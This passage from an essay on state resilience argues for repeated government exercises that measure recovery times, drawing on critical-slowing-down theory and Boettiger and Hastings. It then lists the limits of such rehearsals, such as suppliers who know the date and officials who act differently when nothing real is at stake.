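Repeated exercises would also produce data on recovery times, which yearly democracy scores lack. The theory of critical slowing down concerns recovery from small disturbances, and an exercise is a small disturbance that the government can repeat. If the average recovery time rose from four hours to nine over a year, officials would know that the substitute was getting worse while they could still fix it. Boettiger and Hastings similarly recommend repeated experiments, because researchers then see every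 result and not just the collapses.

Rehearsals have limits. A supplier that knows the date can prepare. Detailed results would show an owner where the state is weakest, so the government should give them to a legislative committee before publishing a summary. Officials may also act more bravely in an exercise than when a real service is at stake. No exercise can show whether a president or a party would accept losing an election.
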